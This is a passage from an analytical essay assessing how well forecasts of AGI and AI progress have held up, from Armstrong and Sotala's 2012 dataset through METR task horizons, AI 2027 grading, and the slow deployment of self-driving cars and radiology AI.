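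Until recently, OpenAI had a more direct interest in the term, because its contract with Microsoft gave AGI legal consequences. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and until then OpenAI could offer its programming interface only through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Declaring AGI would therefore have freed OpenAI from obligations to its largest partner, a larger gain than most software firms of the 1990s could expect from an announcement.

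The definition of AGI also changed, and the programmer Simon Willison has collected the successive versions. At one stage, according to documents that OpenAI gave its investors, AGI meant systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. This had little to do with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause from their deal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments to it will continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

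The change removed a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI early, which should make a future declaration slightly more credible. But it also removed Microsoft's reason to dispute one, and left the panel without a purpose. While the clause existed, Microsoft was well informed and had a lot of money at stake, so it would have opposed a false declaration.

The penalties for being wrong about AGI are at least as weak as they were for software. An AGI forecast is an opinion about the future, so proving that the firm knew it was false would be even harder than for a release date. Investors can sue over misleading optimism, but they have trouble winning. In 1991 a California jury found that Apple had misled investors about its Lisa computer and a disk drive, but the judge set aside the verdict, which could have cost more than $100 million. The damage to forecasters' reputations has also been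 mild. Herbert Simon's chess forecast was off by 30 years, and he still called his 1957 predictions a success.

With penalties this small, the model of Bayus, Jain and Rao implies that rivals and customers should ignore the announcements. Choi and colleagues' model suggests the same for a firm that believes AGI is the last product that will matter. Such a firm has no later sales to protect, so it resembles a firm in the final round of the model, where announcements carry no information. A firm that expects to sell a new system every few months for the next decade has much more reason to be careful about what it announces.

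### Where the comparison breaks down

AI firms sell working products, so their customers can use the current system and see whether it improves on the last one, whereas Copland's intended customers had only previews. Until the April 2026 agreement, Microsoft paid out 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder. People were buying the models, whatever anyone thought of the forecasts. These sales don't show that AGI is near. A product can be useful even when hopes for its successors are inflated, as R1 was at DEC. But an AI firm's record of releases is available as evidence, and frequent releases give the firm a reputation to lose.

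The larger difference is that nobody can calculate a delay for AGI. The 3.5-month figure could be calculated because each of the 123 products had a promised date and a recognisable moment of arrival. AGI claims often give a date or a range, but they seldom specify the product. The $100 billion profit target was an exception, since an accountant could have checked it, but it measured commercial success more than ability. A system that matched people at most intellectual tasks might miss the target if it were cheap, and a narrower system might meet it by selling extremely well.

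For the same reason, the 1985–1995 figures don't justify simply adding three or four months to an AGI forecast. The makers of those products mostly knew how to build them but were unsure how long the work would take. Researchers disagree about whether current methods will lead to AGI at all. AMA's *Scholarly Insights* (2017), a digest of marketing research, reports a similar limit on investors' judgment. Early share-price reactions predict a new product's success only under certain conditions, including a detailed and truthful announcement, a modest improvement on existing products and a market without too much competition. An AGI forecast may be truthful, but it usually meets none of the other conditions listed here.

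The software figures are more relevant when an AI company promises a named model or feature by a stated month, because that is an ordinary preannouncement and outsiders can record any delay.

Another difference is that vaporware dates move later with each update, while some AGI forecasts, including Demis Hassabis's, have moved earlier. Someone who wanted only to keep an audience waiting would have no need to bring the date forward, so these revisions are evidence against that motive. An earlier date may still suit someone who wants money or political attention now.

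Finally, an early announcement may encourage rivals instead of deterring them. In the model of Bayus, Jain and Rao, an early date persuades the rival that it would arrive too late to make money. But a firm that says AGI is a few years off also tells rivals that the potential reward is enormous and that the methods work. In Ofek and Turut's model, a firm with good judgment stays silent to avoid giving rivals that encouragement. Japan's Fifth Generation project encouraged rivals in this way in the 1980s, when the American and British governments responded by funding programmes of their own.

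Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, has also entered the field. The companies' October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, according to PPC Land. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft had its own frontier models competing with OpenAI's. Microsoft had commercial reasons to depend less on OpenAI regardless of what OpenAI said about AGI, so its entry doesn't prove that the forecasts attracted it. But if OpenAI's executives hoped that talk of AGI would keep competitors away, it didn't deter Microsoft, the company that knew their technology best.

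## How past AI forecasts turned out, 2012–2026

A forecaster's motives matter less once other people can check the results. Every predicted date for AGI that has passed so far has been wrong, starting with those given by the field's founders. But many forecasts of nearer events, such as test scores and company revenues, can now be checked. Forecasters predicted some kinds of events too early and others too late.

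### The 95 predictions and a spreadsheet error

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from writings going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

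The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. That distance suits a forecaster because it is close enough to make present work seem important but too distant to be refuted during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and they rejected the theory because only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death.

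Their most striking claim was that expertise made no difference. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 predictions by non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. One possible entry for the method was "expert authority", which apparently covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good, who had kept postponing the date he predicted for an ultraintelligent machine, appeared in both groups.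 Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
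| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

So the groups' predictions differed. The data are very sparse, as Armstrong warned, and AGI researchers' optimism may come from selection, since people who think AGI is a century away are less likely to make a career of it. The correction removes the evidence that experts know no more than laypeople, but it doesn't show that they know more. Even after the correction, every group except the last still favored dates roughly 20 years ahead.

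The similarity to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed by then, which excluded most long-range forecasts. And 15 cases are too few for a detailed comparison.

The collection was narrow. In the version Muehlhauser studied, 46 of the 65 forecasts came from the three small circles he identified, including 23 from a single series of interviews. MIRI's contractors had assembled the original collection, and most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. People with different acquaintances might have found quite different forecasts.

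### The argument from past failure

This history is much better evidence that the forecasters' method is poor than that AGI is not near. Sceptics often combine the two conclusions, arguing that experts have said since the 1950s that human-level AI was a few decades away and have been wrong every time, so the experts who say it now are probably wrong too.

Predictions that AGI would arrive in 1980 or 2000 were wrong whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130. Their failure is equally certain in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence for either date over the other.

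Past forecasting failures can reduce the weight of a new forecast. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, then hears an expert predict exactly that. The reader thinks experts would say so with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the reader's estimate rises to 43%. The reader then learns about the past failures and decides that experts say "within 20 years" about 35% of the time whether or not it is true. The ratio falls to 1 and the estimate returns to 20%. It would fall below 20% only if experts predicted AGI more often when it was far away than when it was close, and the record gives no reason to think they do.

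Seventy years without AGI count against the view that it is easy to build. This evidence comes from the absence of AGI rather than from failed forecasts, so it would be just as strong if nobody had made any. Readers whose starting probability already accounts for it should not count it again.

Old failures also count less against a new forecast if the new forecaster works differently. Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting when AI will arrive, mainly because they get no feedback on their predictions, and many only reported a feeling. They expected better results from people who break the problem into parts, build a model that others can inspect, and publish interim predictions. They also distinguished progress that needs only work and money, which they called "grind", from progress that needs a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Anyone who predicts that AI will arrive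 when computers reach a certain speed is assuming that only grind remains, an assumption that many of the forecasters in the collection never defended.

AI researchers have not kept predicting that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a fixed number of years away. In the surveys that Grace led, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2060 in both 2016 and 2022, and by 2047 in 2023. If they had been saying "20 years" out of habit, the date would have become one year later every year. Instead, it hardly changed for six years and then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers may have overreacted to that one product.

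Each of those surveys had a different set of respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that surveys the same 339 experts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity was an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals barely changed their answers.

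On some questions, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel predict what the panel itself will later conclude. Readers objected to how *Introducing LEAP* (2025) framed one of these questions, and the institute revised its first report. The panel's median AGI forecast of 2050 comes from the same kind of question, so it is partly a forecast of the panel's later opinion.

### Forecasts that came due

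In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned the performance of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

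| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected these results later than they came, and the superforecasters were further off. The four errors share a cause, the rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who gave that improvement a 10% chance would look bad on all four questions.

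The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

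Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two rules that require no expertise, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The questions suited these rules, since many were about rare disasters that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

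A later survey tested people who expected AI to advance quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people, many of whom found the survey through an AI newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
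| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who called computers and technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

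The survey's respondents were close on most of the benchmarks, too low on two and somewhat too high on one. They were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have led them to predict only $19.2 billion. They were too early on public concern.

The *State of AI Report* offers a rougher base rate for one-year predictions. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025 and later graded, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 were wrong. So slightly fewer than half of these predictions, made by people who follow AI professionally, came fully true within a year.

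In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule. They took its age as a weak sign that a proof was not close. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that the expert panel first gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040, and a 20% chance by 2030. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. A single event can't refute a 20% forecast, but the proof, like the olympiad gold medal, came earlier than most experts thought likely.

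### METR's task-length trend

If simple trends do as well as experts, the natural one to extend is METR's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take.
2. It gives each AI model the same tasks, with six attempts at each.
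3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The result, called a time horizon, measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

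In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For the leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about an hour. At that rate, it would have reached four hours by May 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that METR's figure for a preview of Claude Mythos that month was roughly 16 hours, which is four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months.

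Forecasts that extended the published trend therefore predicted progress too late, and so did some that expected the trend to speed up. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a number deliberately set above the long-run trend. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two successive rounds of new models that also exceeded the expectations of a forecaster there.

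The expert panel had similar trouble forecasting the stricter 80% time horizon. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of just over 3 hours for Mythos. That increase was already more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected by the end of the year.

The exact speed of progress is much less certain than its direction. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that were too hard for it, and METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because one version of GPT-4 lost 57% of its score and GPT-5 gained 55% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR had measured human times for only 5 of the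 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were still reporting fast progress that was getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

People also disagree about what the trend means for ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are artificial and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier tasks. The people it times also lack the background knowledge of someone who already does the job, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new contractor's work.

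Evidence from workplaces suggests a large gap between how AI performs on tests and how it performs at real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. It finds that the length of real tasks AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So forecasters who extended METR's curve underestimated progress on the tests, but anyone who used the curve to predict what AI could do in an office expected those abilities too early.

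### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate programming and then reach superintelligence, both in 2027. It included many figures and dates for the months before then, so that readers could check the scenario against events.

Two of the authors published the first grades in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A pace converts to a date by simple division:

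actual wait = predicted wait ÷ pace

The scenario's takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence runs from about 20 to about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 31 to about 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to the period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

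The 65% figure averages predictions that were too high with others that were too low. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The average rises to 75% if every prediction has equal weight, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. The scenario's published graph of task lengths was also faulty. Actual progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace implied by the underlying model.

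The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the predictions again in mid-2026 and raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. The increase may partly reflect a change in what was graded, because the group had dropped its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the miss on SWE-bench. Its largest error was in expecting far more Americans to name AI as an issue in a survey, which showed no progress toward the predicted level. The group had also expected China to have brought its leading AI projects together by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. Like the 421 forecasters, the group expected people and governments to respond sooner than they did.

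These authors graded their own work, but some outsiders have moved closer to their views. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the scenario before it was published and found it far-fetched. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its predictions looked "scarily close" to reality and that he was changing his forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades an older essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

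None of these grades tests the main claim of *AI 2027*, that automated programming would lead to superintelligence within about a year. Revenue and computing power could follow the scenario closely even if this never happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would be sure, even at the end of 2026, whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

The group now relies less on METR's trend, because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation of programming, or whether any length would. It prefers to use "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It wants to know when AI will be so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In its simplest model, the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

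months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Since an uplift of 1 means no speedup, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. The present uplift is the weak point. A METR study found at most 1.2, though METR thought its result too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 33 months if the present uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.

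This makes the forecast easy to inspect, but the group also made it harder to refute. The forecast's dates now apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a date passes without the predicted AI, the group can attribute the delay to regulation or caution, so a fair check would need a record of what slowed the work.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and company founder, has the longest public record among forecasters who expected slow progress. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Many readers thought he was very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that the predictions had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic".

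Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so every delay counts as a success. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a perfect record for decades. Brooks chose nearer dates, which took more courage, but his success rate still can't be compared directly with that of people who predicted when things would happen. His few predictions that something would happen by a given year were riskier. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies offering them have paused their flights.

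Brooks's strongest results concern machines that operate in the physical world. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived and counted six as correct, all but the one about flights to the edge of space. One of the six was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He had seen no solid demonstration of a robot that could do even one of these tasks reliably, and no laboratory had shown a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home.

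Brooks also uses a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted one but rely on human help, such as driverless taxis with remote staff. This guards against inflated claims, but it also lets him decide that an apparent failure of his prediction doesn't count. He also scores himself generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that between 2023 and 2027 researchers would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, and he counts language models as that thing. But language models are a product of deep learning, and Brooks admits he did not foresee them.

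Another surprise for him was SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. The rocket already worked in 2018, and SpaceX flew it more and more often. AI forecasters similarly underestimated growth in test scores and revenue, where companies were putting more money into methods that already worked. Their forecasts were more often too early where progress depended on robots in ordinary homes or on a change in public opinion. Technologies that already work don't always grow faster than forecast, however, since carbon capture and green hydrogen also worked in 2022 and still grew much more slowly than experts expected.

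### Does short-range accuracy carry over to AGI?

So far, forecasters' accuracy about the next few years has not helped show whose longer-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

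One reason is that people can agree on test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. In early 2025 Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil argued that it was several decades away. They disagreed mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, which benchmark scores can't settle.

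Superforecasters as a group no longer seem more cautious than experts about when AGI will arrive. On the 2026 panel, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' date. The question in the 2022 tournament was about a much nearer date. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave a 9% chance.

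## From demonstration to wide use, 2012–2026

Forecasters have found it especially hard to predict when a new AI capability will spread widely enough to change the economy. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what the world would look like in 2026. According to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but those about its effects on society were mostly not even in the right direction, a point Kokotajlo has conceded.

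### Where the delay comes from

A demonstration usually covers common situations, while a product also has to cope with rare ones, and rare failures take a long time even to measure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the cars killed nobody, one could be 95% confident that they did no worse than people after

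miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ (deaths per mile) = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Small error rates also compound over a long task. A system that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, completes all 20 only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them 82% of the time. In METR's measurements, the preview of Claude Mythos succeeded half the time on tasks of about 16 hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about three hours.

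An AI system can be less accurate in use than in its developer's tests. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

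Somebody has to check unreliable work, which costs time. Suppose a person could do a task alone in *T* hours, an AI system succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt is worthless. The person saves time on average only if

hours spent instructing and checking < *p* × *T*

If a system succeeds half the time on a three-hour task and a person redoes the failures, it saves time only when checking its work takes less than an hour and a half. Where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, as it can in law or medicine, even a cheap and fairly accurate system may save nothing.

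Most jobs also include work that no test covers. If AI takes over a share *a* of a job and does that share *s* times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*]

If AI instantly does half of a worker's job, the worker finishes only twice as fast. To make a job go 20 times as fast, AI has to take over at least 95% of it.

Test designers tend to leave out the awkward parts of the work because a computer can't grade them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that developers sometimes train their systems for the tests, and that many tests compare a system with older systems instead of with people. Epoch AI tested systems on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. They did a lot of useful work, but an employer would still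 need someone to find and supply what was missing.

### Self-driving cars

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's cars were already driving on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted.

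Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has made many more promises, and bigger ones.

| Date of promise | What Musk promised | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About the end of 2017 | Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars at the start of 2026 |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date. A customer reported a supervised coast-to-coast drive around the end of 2025 |
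| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| July 2025 | Driverless rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Tesla offered rides only around Austin and, with a driver, San Francisco |

Tesla supported the 2016 promise with a video of a car driving itself, in which it claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla engineer who had worked on the video, later testified that the car had followed a route the team had mapped beforehand. Reuters reported in January 2023 that drivers had taken over during practice runs and that a test car had hit a fence while parking.

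Outsiders could not have known that in 2016, but by early 2017 they had better evidence than the video. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the driver took over. For 2016, Tesla reported 182 takeovers in 550 miles, or one every three miles. Google's project reported 124 in about 636,000 miles, or one every 5,100. The companies tested on different roads and had some freedom in deciding which takeovers counted, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. The reports gave readers reason to trust Google's schedule more than Musk's. It would have been a mistake to conclude from Musk's missed dates that driverless taxis were not coming, because Google's project, renamed Waymo, went on to operate them.

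Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver, about as far as all Americans drive in 20 minutes. That was less than half of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation for deaths. Waymo could still show that its cars caused far fewer serious injuries than human drivers, because injuries are much more common than deaths and need fewer miles to measure.

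Rare events still cause trouble, and a single accident can set a company back years, whatever its average safety record. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's software correctly treated them as stop signs, but it sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, fared worse. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into the car's path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

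### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years (by 2021), though he allowed that it might take ten (by 2026).

Radiology looked like an ideal case because image-recognition networks had improved quickly since 2012 and hospitals had large stores of digital scans with recorded diagnoses. A year after Hinton spoke, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2017) reported that a network had detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. Zech and colleagues (2018) then tested similar networks on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and accuracy fell in three of five comparisons. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray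 came from. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, they could use this information to score well.

American demand for radiologists kept growing even though regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. In 2025 training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, 4% more than the year before, and average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025). The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses many AI radiology products, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton gave his advice.

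Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. By the formula above, software that read every image instantly would let a radiologist do about 1.6 times as much work. Growing demand for scans could absorb much of that extra capacity, and faster reading may lead doctors to order more scans.

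Evidence that AI can safely take over part of the work of reading mammograms has come slowly. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software was used to select which mammograms needed two radiologists and which needed only one. Screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers than screening without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The final results appeared only in January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began, because researchers also had to wait to see whether the screening had missed cancers that would show up before the next appointment.

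Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable defence of his forecast, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists in the United States usually train for at least five years after medical school and then work for decades, so the advice was sound only if AI would soon replace most of the job, and Hinton had evidence about only one task.

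### Software

If AI can spread quickly in any field, it should do so in software development, where there are fewer obstacles. Developers can try a new tool on the day it comes out, usually without a regulator's permission, and automatic tests catch many of its mistakes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The deadline for the first forecast was September 2025 at the latest, and for the second, March 2026. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions, but he did not say whose code he meant. Google had reported in October 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American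 programmers posted on GitHub at the end of 2024. Amodei's first forecast therefore required the share to roughly triple in half a year.

In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic. A company spokesperson gave *Fortune* a range of 70–90% in January 2026. Google DeepMind, a leading competitor, reported only "more than 75%" by October 2026, a year after the first deadline, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The forecast was roughly right for Amodei's own company, and its error was small compared with the delays in driving and radiology.

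However, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of work it does. At Google DeepMind, programmers handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to AI in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to contribute to the rest. A company can therefore meet Amodei's target while most of its programmers are still busy.

METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI made programmers faster, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large, well-known projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed to use AI, they mostly chose the programming tool Cursor and Anthropic's Claude models.

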